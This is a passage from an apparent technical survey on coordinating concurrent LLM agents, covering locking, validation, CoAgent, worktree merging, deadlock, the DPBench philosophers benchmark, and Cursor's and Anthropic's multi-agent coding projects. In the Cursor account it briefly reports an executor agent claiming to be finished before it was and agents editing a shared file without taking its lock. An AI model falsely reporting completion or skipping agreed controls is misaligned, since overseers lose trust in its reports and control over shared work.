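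Long inference lengthens the delays from locking and increases the work lost when validation fails. If an agent locks a configuration file, reads it and then reasons for five minutes, other agents can't change the file for at least that long. With validation, no agent waits, but a single conflict can force an agent to discard five minutes of inference.

Agents also read far more than they need, such as entire repositories or the full list of services in a cluster, and under either method each item they read can cause a conflict. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent reads a fraction f of all items while other agents change m items chosen at random. Its work passes validation with probability (1 − f)^m. With twenty changes, an agent that has read 5% of the items passes about 36% of the time, and one that has read half passes about once in a million attempts. Locking has a similar problem,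 since two agents that both read widely and then try to write can block each other.

Lyu and colleagues point out another difficulty, which faster models wouldn't remove. Validation needs a private buffer, but a live cluster doesn't have one. An agent debugging the cluster must make a change and see what happens before it can choose the next step. Locking sometimes has to stop an agent halfway and undo its writes, but it cannot undo a payment or an e-mail.

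### Khan's hierarchy of guarantees

In June 2026, Khan, an independent researcher, published a hierarchy of guarantees for agents, with computer-checked proofs. In Khan's model, an agent's operation reads some items, generates output, and then commits all its writes in one step.

Each level of the hierarchy rules out one more failure than the level below it. The hierarchy covers stale reads, reordered tool effects, *causal cascades* and *phantom tools*. In a causal cascade, an agent's work survives even though it depends on a result the system has since withdrawn. In a phantom tool failure, an agent plans to use a tool that is removed before the agent can call it.

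| Level | Failure newly ruled out | Tests in addition to the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | live agents |
| L1 | stale read | live agents |
| L2 | causal cascade | replayed sessions of live agents |
| L3 | reordered tool effects | simulated schedules; model-issued calls with simulated tools |
| L4 | phantom tool | simulated schedules |

Khan used a model checker, which explores every state of a small system, to find an example of each failure with at most two agents. Khan then verified 274 statements with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The proofs show that each detector reports a failure exactly when a recorded run meets the corresponding definition, though the detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition that can raise false alarms. They also show that each level has a program that prevents its failures in every state the program can reach.

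The proofs depend on Verus, on two assumptions about how the programs encode names and empty values, and on the computer's ordinary locks working as documented. Khan admits that the list of levels is trivial on its own, since one could add the four failures in 24 different orders. The list is useful because each level comes with a working program.

Khan's counterexample shows that giving each agent a consistent snapshot of everything it reads isn't enough to prevent stale reads. The snapshot is correct when the agent reads it, but the data may change before the agent commits. The system must either keep the items the agent read from changing until then or check them again at commit time.

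The check must also cover agents that only read. One version of Khan's validating program skipped them, as database software often does. In 3 of 100 sessions of a support workflow, an agent read the first version of a ticket and passed on its conclusion, and the system did not detect that the ticket had changed.

Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, where the software gave no sign that anything was missing. The example came from an open issue and the project's own regression test. Khan proved that the fix raises the relevant part of the program from L0 to L1.

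#### Deterministic generation

Khan's model assumes *deterministic generation*, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Some workflow software enforces this by recording each model response and replaying it after a restart. Most agents sample their output, so they don't satisfy the assumption.

The proofs about recorded runs do not use this assumption, so they hold regardless. The assumption matters when someone interprets a detected stale read as harmful, because a real agent might have done the same thing after reading the new value.

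Khan measured how often a stale value changed an agent's output by giving agents the same context with either the old value or the new one. In a controlled test, the priority an agent gave a support ticket changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan then repeated the comparison on stale reads from recorded sessions, where the agent had always read an item before anyone had filled it in. A reviewer's verdict changed in all 43 cases and an engineer's solution in 18 of 33. An editor's text changed in none of 100 cases, because the editor was writing a definition that did not depend on what it had read.

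The number of stale reads is therefore an upper limit on how many did harm in the recorded runs. Even a count of zero does not show that a workflow is safe, because a later run may contain a stale read.

#### The price of prevention

Khan compared locking and validation with an unprotected system on three small workflows, using 900 sessions each with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation added no detectable cost, though a smaller study of matched sessions found that it used about 8% more tokens in one workflow. Locking cost about the same as no protection in two workflows, but in the support workflow it cost 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude.

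These figures for token use may be too low. In a workflow where an editor and a reviewer shared a document, both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session. A system that retried until the reviewer's change was saved would have used more tokens.

Khan also ran up to sixteen agents on the same data to measure how many extra tokens validation uses as conflicts increase. The percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the abort rate, or roughly one repeated generation for every failed validation. Token use therefore rises by about 11% if one attempt in ten fails and nearly doubles if nine in ten fail.

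Lyu and colleagues measured a much higher overhead for validation, 1.83 times the tokens of a serial run. Their workloads forced a conflict in almost every trial, and each failure discarded a whole task rather than one short generation. The two studies are compatible, since both found that the overhead depends on how often work fails validation and how much the system then discards. Neither study establishes how often work fails validation in ordinary deployments.

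### Separate copies, merged later

Each programmer works in a private copy of the repository, rarely locking files, and merges the changes when they are ready. This resembles optimistic validation, except that the programmer repairs a conflict instead of starting again.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system built on this practice. A manager agent works out which parts of a job depend on others, then hands out the parts that are ready. Each engineer agent tests and commits its changes in its own *worktree*, a separate working copy of the repository, and the manager merges them into the main version. If the merge fails, the engineer agent that made the commit fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

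Geng and Neubig compared this arrangement with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. That team's manager told the engineers to keep out of each other's files, but nothing enforced the instruction. The table gives the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in percent.

| Task | Single agent | Shared workspace | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers (PaperBench) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
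| Writing Python libraries (Commit0-Lite) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The team in the shared workspace took more steps than the team with separate worktrees on both tasks, so the advantage of worktrees didn't come from taking more steps. On PaperBench, the shared-workspace team did worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig point out that PaperBench tasks come with no file structure, so the manager has to invent a way to divide the work.

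Yang and colleagues accurately quote the PaperBench scores as evidence that concurrency control affects results, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Geng and Neubig's significance tests compare CAID only with the single agent, not with the shared workspace. Results also vary greatly between runs. On one of the sixteen libraries in Commit0-Lite, one CAID run passed 8.7% of the tests and another passed 34.3%. In the worse run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on. A difference that large in one library moves the average by 1.6 points, more than half of the gap between shared and separate workspaces.

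Working in parallel didn't save time either, partly because merges and their tests ran one after another. CAID took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench, at about twice the cost, and 2.3 times as long on Commit0-Lite, at about four times the cost. Increasing the number of engineers from four to eight lowered the Commit0-Lite score.

Changes can also merge cleanly but fail to work together. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent writes code that calls a function in another file, while a second agent renames that function. They edit different files, so Git finds no conflict, but the program fails. Tests can catch this if they cover the call.

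For the same reason, giving agents separate files to write isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Code's agent teams instruct agents to work on different sets of files. If the agents comply, they can't overwrite each other, but they still read files that others are changing. The agents in the canary release wrote to separate objects, and the release still failed. They also couldn't have worked on private copies, because the cluster was a single live system.

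Some systems avoid merge conflicts by allowing only operations that give the same result in any order, such as adding entries to a set. All copies then end up the same, but Yang and colleagues note that the resulting state may still break the application's rules. For example, two agents could each add a booking for the last free room, and every copy would contain both bookings.

### CoAgent

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, lets agents work directly on live state and repairs conflicts as they appear. A language model can often judge whether a change affects its plan, which an ordinary database program can't do, so CoAgent notifies an agent of a relevant change and leaves it to redo whatever the change affects.

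The protocol works as follows.

1. At launch, CoAgent numbers the agents. The final result must equal that of running them one after another in this order.
2. Agents act only through tools that declare which items they read and write.
3. A read returns the value left by the reader and lower-numbered agents. CoAgent hides changes by higher-numbered agents, even if they have already happened. It can do this by keeping a copy of a file after each write, or by recording what a read would have returned. If neither is possible, it temporarily undoes the higher-numbered agents' changes.
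4. A write takes effect immediately unless a higher-numbered agent has already written to the same item. If that agent replaced the whole value, CoAgent records the late write and leaves the live value alone. Otherwise it undoes the higher-numbered agent's write, applies the late one and restores the correct order.
5. If an agent changes something that a higher-numbered agent has read, CoAgent sends the reader a notice before its next inference. The reader decides whether its work needs repair.
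6. A reversible write tool prepares its inverse before it acts. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the contents.
7. If an action can't be reversed, such as a payment or an e-mail, CoAgent holds it back until every lower-numbered agent has committed.

In the stock count example, suppose A is number 1 and B is number 2, but B acts first. B reads 10 and writes 9. When A reads the count, CoAgent hides B's write and returns 10, so A also writes 9. CoAgent records A's write as the earlier one and notifies B that A has set the count to 9. B then subtracts its own sale again and writes 8, the correct count.

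Notices go only from lower-numbered agents to higher-numbered ones because two-way notices could keep agents busy forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. Both write 4. With two-way notices, each then learns that the other value has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. In CoAgent, only B gets a notice. A sets x to 4 and is finished. B learns that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops. Running A and then B would give the same result.

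The numbering also explains why the result is serializable. Once every notice has been dealt with, all the arrows in the precedence graph point from lower to higher numbers, so they can't form a cycle. This holds for every schedule, but only under three assumptions about the agents:

- Each agent succeeds when it runs alone, and the tasks make sense in every serial order.
- Each agent acts only through registered tools, these tools touch only the items they declare, and the agent deals with any notice before it acts again.
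- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

The third assumption is the most demanding, because CoAgent's correctness depends on the model's judgement. Ordinary code delivers the notice, but it doesn't prevent the conflict as it does with locking. Rule 7 can also cause delays. If agent 1 hangs, agent 2 can't send an e-mail until agent 1 recovers or somebody removes it.

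The second assumption depends on complete tool declarations, because CoAgent sends no notice of a change that a tool doesn't declare. A general command line can't provide these declarations, since nobody can say in advance what a command will touch. Lyu and colleagues therefore use another agent, the ToolSmith, to build suitable tools on demand. Over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks it built 25 tools, including 12 for writing, all with working inverses. An agent using these tools passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using the command line. The comparison had no concurrent workers, so it shows that the tools are useful but doesn't test whether their declarations are complete.

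Other systems rely less on the model's judgement. Atomix, for instance, wraps tool calls in transactions. According to Lyu and colleagues, it settles conflicts one resource at a time and doesn't cover what an agent still believes from earlier reads. Such a belief caused the error in the canary release.

### The canary release under five methods

Lyu and colleagues ran the canary release with each method. Agent A had to repair the faulty services, and agent B had to create a canary matching one of them.

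| Method | Time | Correct canary? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | yes |
| Optimistic validation | 63.7 s | yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | yes |

With locking, both agents began by reading widely and taking shared locks. After about 16 seconds, each needed to write something the other had locked. The system stopped B so that A could continue. B restarted but soon had to wait again, and spent about 21 seconds suspended in total. Since B also had to repeat all its work, the run took slightly longer than running the agents one after the other.

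With validation, both agents worked without interruption. But B had started by inspecting the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs conflicted with B's reads. A committed first, so B failed validation and discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only one detail of the canary was out of date.

With CoAgent, A came first in the fixed order, so A was right to leave the canary off its list. At 15.7 seconds, A repaired the service that B had copied, and CoAgent notified B. B reread the version, saw that only the canary's version was wrong, and corrected it with one call. B completed the repair 6.4 seconds after A's write, compared with about 29 seconds for the restart under validation. The run used 20% more tokens than running the agents one after the other.

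### Results over ten workloads

The canary release was one of ten workloads. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office benchmark and five from a benchmark for maintaining live clusters. Neither benchmark has agents competing for the same objects, so the researchers added a second agent to each task and designed its job to cause a conflict. They ran every method ten times on each workload, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

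| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | near 1× | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness about 5% below serial |

In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which is plausible, but the error rate matters more as groups of agents grow. If a run contained twenty such judgements and each had an independent 5% chance of error, all twenty would be right about 36% of the time.

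The experiment tested only two agents at a time. With ten trials per workload, a true success rate of around 70% could still produce a perfect score. The workloads also guaranteed a conflict, which favours CoAgent over validation. Khan's results suggest that validation would add little overhead on tasks where agents seldom touch the same things. Validation also doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

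Private copies or validation therefore seem the better first choice for agents whose work stays in files or database rows. CoAgent makes more sense for live systems that cannot be copied, if someone can tolerate or catch an occasional wrong judgement.

### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures. The figure they cite for inter-agent misalignment comes from a catalogue called MAST. They also link 67.1% of failures on a benchmark called Silo-Bench to concurrency. Of all Silo-Bench failures, 37.2% were premature submissions, which they attribute to missing synchronisation, and 29.9% were failures to reach consensus, which they attribute to conflicting states.

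Like "misalignment", these labels don't identify a cause. An agent may submit too early because nothing made it wait for the others, or because it wrongly believed it had finished. Agents can also fail to reach consensus even when messages arrive on time. In the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, every message arrived before the next round began, yet most groups failed to agree.

Khan tested the MAST data more directly by running the stale-read detector on its recorded sessions. Of 1,242 public recordings, Khan could convert 600 into the required format. The detector found no stale reads in those 600, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.6% of such recordings contain one.

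This result counts against the broad claim but doesn't refute it. Few of the converted recordings contained any shared item that one agent read and another might later change, so the detector had little to find. More than half of the collection was never converted. Khan's conversion also covered only tool calls, while Yang and colleagues count messages as shared state too. A detector that tracks only tool calls would miss one of their examples, in which an agent starts on a plan before it receives a correction that another agent has already sent.

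A system's design seems to be a better guide to its risk of shared-state failures than any overall percentage. Khan ran 100 sessions of each of six workflows modelled on published templates for agent frameworks. Stale reads occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions of the one workflow in which agents shared an editable workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to systems where agents read or change shared state during long periods of inference. The claim is well supported for those systems, but the failure catalogues don't show what share of all failures occurs in them.

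Some of the other evidence doesn't address whether shared state stays correct. In a coding system called CodeR, the share of solved tasks fell from 22% to 10% when researchers removed the graph that ordered the work. But the graph is also a plan, and losing a plan could hurt a single agent too. In another system, MegaAgent, parallel scheduling cut the running time from 4,505 to 800 seconds, but that result doesn't measure correctness.

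A better test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks both in parallel and one at a time, with enough repetitions to average out the models' randomness. If a failure is common in parallel runs and rare in serial ones, concurrency is the likely cause. Lyu and colleagues' ten workloads show this pattern, but they were built to, and nobody appears to have applied the test to the failures in MAST or Silo-Bench.

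## Deadlock and the division of work

In the canary release under locking, each agent held locks that the other needed, and neither could continue until the system stopped one of them. This is a *deadlock*, in which every member of a group waits for something that only another waiting member can release. Designers can prevent deadlocks under every schedule, but agents then spend more time waiting. Many developers therefore try to divide the work so that agents rarely need the same thing.

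### Five philosophers and five forks

Edsger Dijkstra described the standard example of deadlock in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher alternates between thinking and eating, and needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose every philosopher picks up the left fork, then the right one, and puts both down after eating. Two philosophers can never hold the same fork, but if all five pick up their left forks at once, each waits for ever for the right one.

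For agents, the forks might be five configuration files, and a meal might be an edit that changes two of them together.

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock:

- *Mutual exclusion*: only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- *Hold and wait*: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource from an agent before it has finished.
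- *Circular wait*: the agents form a circle in which each holds something the next one wants.

Breaking any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, because two agents must not rewrite a file at the same time. Coffman and colleagues credit an engineer named Havender with a way to break each of the other three.

An agent can request everything it needs at once and wait to start until it has all of it. Some resources then sit idle for long periods, and an agent that chooses each step from what it has just read often can't list its needs in advance. An agent can instead release everything it holds whenever the system denies a further request. This works for resources whose state is easy to save and restore, but the state of a half-repaired live cluster isn't. Havender's remaining method is to have all agents acquire resources in one fixed order.

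A system can also let deadlocks happen, search for circles of agents waiting for one another, and stop one agent in each circle, as the system did in the canary release.

### Why a fixed order works

If the forks are numbered from 0 to 4 and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first, four of the philosophers still start with the left fork. The fifth, who sits between forks 4 and 0, now starts with fork 0.

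A circular wait cannot occur if every philosopher takes forks in rising order. Suppose philosopher A is waiting for fork p, which B holds. If B is also waiting, it must be for a fork with a higher number than p. Whoever holds that fork can only be waiting for one with a still higher number, and so on. For the waiting to form a circle, it would have to lead back to fork p, which would then need a higher number than its own.

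The argument doesn't depend on timing, so it holds for every schedule. It also holds for any number of agents and any pattern of sharing. In *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, Dijkstra uses it to show that nobody waits forever, as long as every meal ends and no philosopher waiting for a fork is passed over indefinitely.

Agents have to follow the order even when they discover late that they need another file. An agent that holds file 4 and finds that it also needs file 2 must release file 4, take file 2, and then take file 4 again. By then another agent may have changed file 4, so the first agent has to reread it.

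Dijkstra found the method ugly because the numbering is arbitrary, and he accepted it only where waits are rare and very short. Agents that hold files for minutes make others wait too long to meet that condition. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that a fixed order can leave only one philosopher eating when there are enough forks for two.

This can be as slow as running the agents one after another. Suppose five agents start together and each needs ten minutes for an edit. Agents 0 to 3 take files 0 to 3, and agent 4 waits for file 0. Only agent 3 can get its second file, so it works alone. When it finishes, agent 2 can start, followed by agents 1, 0 and 4. The five edits take fifty minutes, but would take thirty if two agents could work at a time. The textbook's alternative is to divide the forks so that two philosophers share one pair and two others share another,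 which lets at least two eat at any time.

*On the generalized dining philosophers problem* recounts Lehmann and Rabin's proof that identical philosophers without a central coordinator have no deterministic solution that works under every fair schedule. The scheduler can let all of them take each step in turn, so they stay in matching states. If one were about to eat, all would be, which is impossible. A numbering breaks the symmetry, and so can random choices. The result is relevant to five copies of one model with the same prompt because they start out nearly identical.

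### Livelock and starvation

In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress. Suppose agents A and B both need files x and y. A takes x while B takes y. Each finds the other file taken, releases its own, and tries again at the same moment. An adversarial scheduler can keep this going forever, and both agents look busy throughout. Dijkstra called this "After you"-"After you" blocking. Making agents release what they hold prevents deadlock, but it can lead to livelock unless they retry at different times.

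In *starvation*, some agents wait indefinitely while others progress. If a philosopher's two neighbours eat in overlapping turns, at least one adjacent fork is always in use, so the philosopher never eats. Dijkstra noted that his own deadlock-free solution allowed this.

He later fixed it with a kind of queue. In the other solution from *Two starvation-free solutions*, a philosopher who gets hungry notes, in one indivisible step, which neighbours are already hungry or eating, and waits only for them. Neighbours who get hungry later can't go first. Since philosophers wait only for those who were there before them, they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. In *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, Chandy and Misra (1984) handle conflicts without a central coordinator by ranking the processes and changing the ranking so that the same one doesn't always win.

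### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of a model play the philosophers for up to 30 time steps. At each step, an agent sees its own state and its two forks, then grabs the left fork, grabs the right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. If two agents grab the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. The benchmark counts a deadlock when agents hold all the forks but no agent has two. It also counts runs that reach the time limit before every agent has eaten enough.

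This definition is broader than the usual one. An agent with one fork could still put it down at the next step, and a run can reach the time limit without any circular wait.

The table gives deadlock rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The agents had only the default instructions and could not send messages.

| Model | Runs per mode | All act at once | Agents act in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
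| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0 (34.2–74.2) | 60.0 (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0 (48.1–85.5) | 25.0 (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7 (59.1–88.2) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0 (74.4–96.5) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3 (5.3–29.7) | 0.0 (0.0–11.4) |

When all the agents acted at once, no model deadlocked less often than agents choosing at random. That fits the theory, because random agents rarely all reach for the same side.

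Acting in turn eliminated deadlock for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in this mode because its runs timed out. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs, compared with 11% for Gemini in successful runs. Grok 4.1 showed a milder version of the same pattern. The zeros in this column may not be reliable. Gemini's groups averaged 0.057 meals per time step, or fewer than two meals in 30 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts unfinished runs as deadlocks.

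Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with all five agents acting at once.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0 (74.4–96.5) |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7 (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0 (0.9–23.6) |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0 (69.9–97.2) |
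| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0 (0.9–23.6) |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0.0 (0.0–16.1) |

One round of communication probably fails because all the agents announce their plans at the same time. If all five say they will take the left fork, none can respond before acting. With three rounds, they can revise their plans, but they needed four to five times as many model calls and did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time.

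The ordering rule needs no messages. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left fork first. This prevents a circular wait at a round table, even though it isn't a single global order, because the agents can't all be holding the fork on the same side. With five agents, the rule produced the most meals of any condition but divided them unevenly. Its fairness score was 0.409, where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.692 for three rounds of messages.

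With ten agents instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10.0% (3.5–25.6). This does not show that larger groups are safer in general, because a circular wait at a round table has to include every agent and so gets harder to produce as the table grows. In a code repository, any two agents that need the same two files can deadlock, and the number of such pairs grows with the group.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome and the model's capability does not. Their results support the claim about the protocol but not the one about capability. They tested most of the protocol changes on one model, and under the same default protocol the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini don't overlap. With 20 runs, even a measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of about one in six. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently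 without an ordering rule.

### Cursor's twenty agents and one lock

Developers can avoid most deadlocks by having each agent claim one task at a time, since an agent that never waits while holding something can't be part of a circular wait. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried this on large software projects. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Lin describes how agents with equal status used a shared file, protected by a lock, to see what others were doing and claim tasks.

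Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, gives the throughput as that of one to three agents. If an agent working alone would hold a lock for a fraction f of its time, no group can do the work of more than 1/f agents. A lock that took up a third to a half of each agent's time would therefore limit the group to the work of two or three agents.

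Some agents forgot to release the lock or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking it. More prompting didn't help. It seems better to let ordinary code take the lock, write the claim and release the lock at once, so that no agent reasons while holding it.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic validation. This reduced the waiting, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems.

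The next designs separated planning from execution. In one version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor assigned parts of it to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed, but the slowest worker held everyone up. Cursor then merged planning into the executor, which sometimes stopped launching workers or claimed to be finished before it was. Lin thinks this happened because the executor had too many jobs.

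In Cursor's final design, a root planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository, and sends a report to the planner that requested it. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and the system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour. Cursor removed an integrator that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small error would halt the system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

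### Sixteen agents building a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a similar pile-up in a project at Anthropic. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The agents had no planner and chose their own tasks.

Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder and sent the change to the main copy through Git. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose a different one. The agent with the claim did the work, merged other agents' changes, sent in its own, and deleted the claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

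Claiming tasks worked while there were many separate failing tests, but compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler he knew worked. A test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the test moved more files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the agents find different bugs in different files. They also had to search for pairs of files that failed only together.

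In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux 6.9. It still relied on GCC to compile the code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

In both accounts, developers at companies that sell coding agents describe their own work. Neither includes controlled trials that changed only the coordination method, and Carlini doesn't report how far one agent would have got with the same budget. They are good evidence that these failures occur, but weak evidence about how much each remedy helps.

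In a later, closer comparison with newer models, Cursor had an old and a new version of the system rebuild the database SQLite from its manual, using the same models and time budget (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, 2026). With Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in just under two hours, when Cursor paused it. The new version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one.

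In the old version, planners also unknowingly built the same component twice. In the new version, planners must ensure that no two branches decide the same question, agents record decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Cursor made all these changes at the same time as it changed its version-control software, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

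### What a claim has to cover

A claim can stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but it doesn't stop an agent from repeating the task later. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured repeated work with 32 simulated agents that followed fixed rules rather than using language models. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a finished task. With claims alone, the share was still 64%. It fell to zero when agents also checked a shared list of finished tasks, and the group completed 8 distinct tasks per round instead of 2.33. Real agents may forget to check the list, so zero is a best case. In the compiler project, agents deleted their claims when they finished, so later agents had to learn what had been done from the code and progress notes.

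Claims also have to cover everything that could conflict. This includes what each task reads as well as what it writes, as UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* point out.

*Claim Plane* (2026) tested advance claims with language-model agents. A planner declared which parts of the code each task would change, and ordinary software checked these claims before allowing any write. Over 30 pairs of features and 360 runs, the share of pairs in which both features worked rose from 23.3% without coordination to 50.0% with it. The 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from 9.6 to 60.0 percentage points. The system made most of the work run one task at a time, so the test showed no gain in speed.

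Claims that are too narrow cause a different problem. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that, on one benchmark, giving each agent separate files cost 60% more than working in sequence and improved the pass rate by only 3.2%. Agents writing files at the same time kept making incompatible assumptions about how the files would connect. The paper proposes giving closely connected files to the same agent.

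A planner can prevent such conflicts only if it sees all the requests. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when two developers independently give their agents tasks in the same repository. In 85 of its 155 test cases, the obvious solutions to the two tasks clash, although a combined solution exists. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of these cases when it had both tasks, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, solved 16%.

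Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right things, but they read messages too late or didn't follow the design they had agreed on. These results suggest that newer models still have trouble coordinating through conversation alone.

### When an agent dies holding a task

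The ways of dividing work also differ in what they need from the schedule and in how much one crash can stop.

| Arrangement | What it needs to make progress | If a worker dies | If a coordinator dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Every assigned worker eventually finishes | Its tasks wait for reassignment | No new tasks go out |
| Self-claimed tasks | Every claim holder eventually finishes or releases its claim | Its task stays blocked unless the claim expires | There is no coordinator, but agents need the shared record |
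| Hierarchy of planners | Workers' reports eventually reach their planner | Its planner must notice and replace it | Its branch stops getting new tasks |

All three can keep two agents off the same task, however fast or slow the agents run, if the coordinator assigns each task only once or if claiming a task is a single indivisible step. Slow agents do more harm when assignments are fixed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured a median delay of 2.64 seconds in teams with preassigned tasks and 1.42 seconds in teams whose agents chose their own tasks and could take over work from a slow agent.

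How many agents a crash stops depends mainly on what the crashed agent was holding. In the compiler project, a crashed agent would leave one claimed task behind while the other fifteen agents carried on. In Cursor's first design, an agent that crashed while holding the lock on the shared file could block all the others. Acquiring locks in a fixed order prevents a circular wait, but it is just as vulnerable to a crash. If agent 3 crashes during its edit in the example with five files, agent 2 waits for it, agent 1 waits for agent 2, agent 0 for agent 1, and agent 4 for agent 0, so all five stop.

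*Generalised Dining Philosophers as Feedback Control* (2018) describes earlier work on *crash failure locality*, which limits how many other processes a crash can affect. The simplest way to limit the damage from an agent's crash is for each agent to claim one task at a time and hold any shared lock only while ordinary code records the claim.

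## Reconstructing what happened from partial records

When a group of agents produces a wrong result, someone has to work out from the logs what each agent did and in what order. Each agent usually has its own log, and the logs often come from machines with different clocks.

Suppose agent A tests a service and agent B deploys new versions of it, under a rule that nobody may deploy while the tests are failing. A's log shows the tests failing from 14:02:07 to 14:02:09. B's log shows a deployment starting at 14:02:10, so B seems to have kept the rule by one second. But if A's clock is two seconds behind B's, the tests were failing until 14:02:11 by B's clock, and B broke the rule.

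Clocks drift apart unless something corrects them. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, put the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, so two such clocks can drift apart by two seconds in twelve days. Regular correction keeps the difference small but never removes it. If the two clocks agree to within half a second, the one-second gap is enough to clear B, but a gap of a tenth of a second would not be.

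### Order without clocks

Lamport defined order by what could have influenced what. One event *happened before* another in any of these cases:

- Both belong to the same agent, and the first came earlier.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. They can be hours apart, as long as no information could have passed between them.

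Agents also influence each other through files and databases. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) therefore also counts one participant's step on a shared object as communication when it affects what another participant gets back from that object.

Lamport gave each agent a counter that rises between events and jumps past the number on any incoming message. If one event happened before another, it has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, because concurrent events can have different numbers too. A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping one counter for every agent:

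1. All counters start at zero.
2. At each event, an agent adds one to its own counter.
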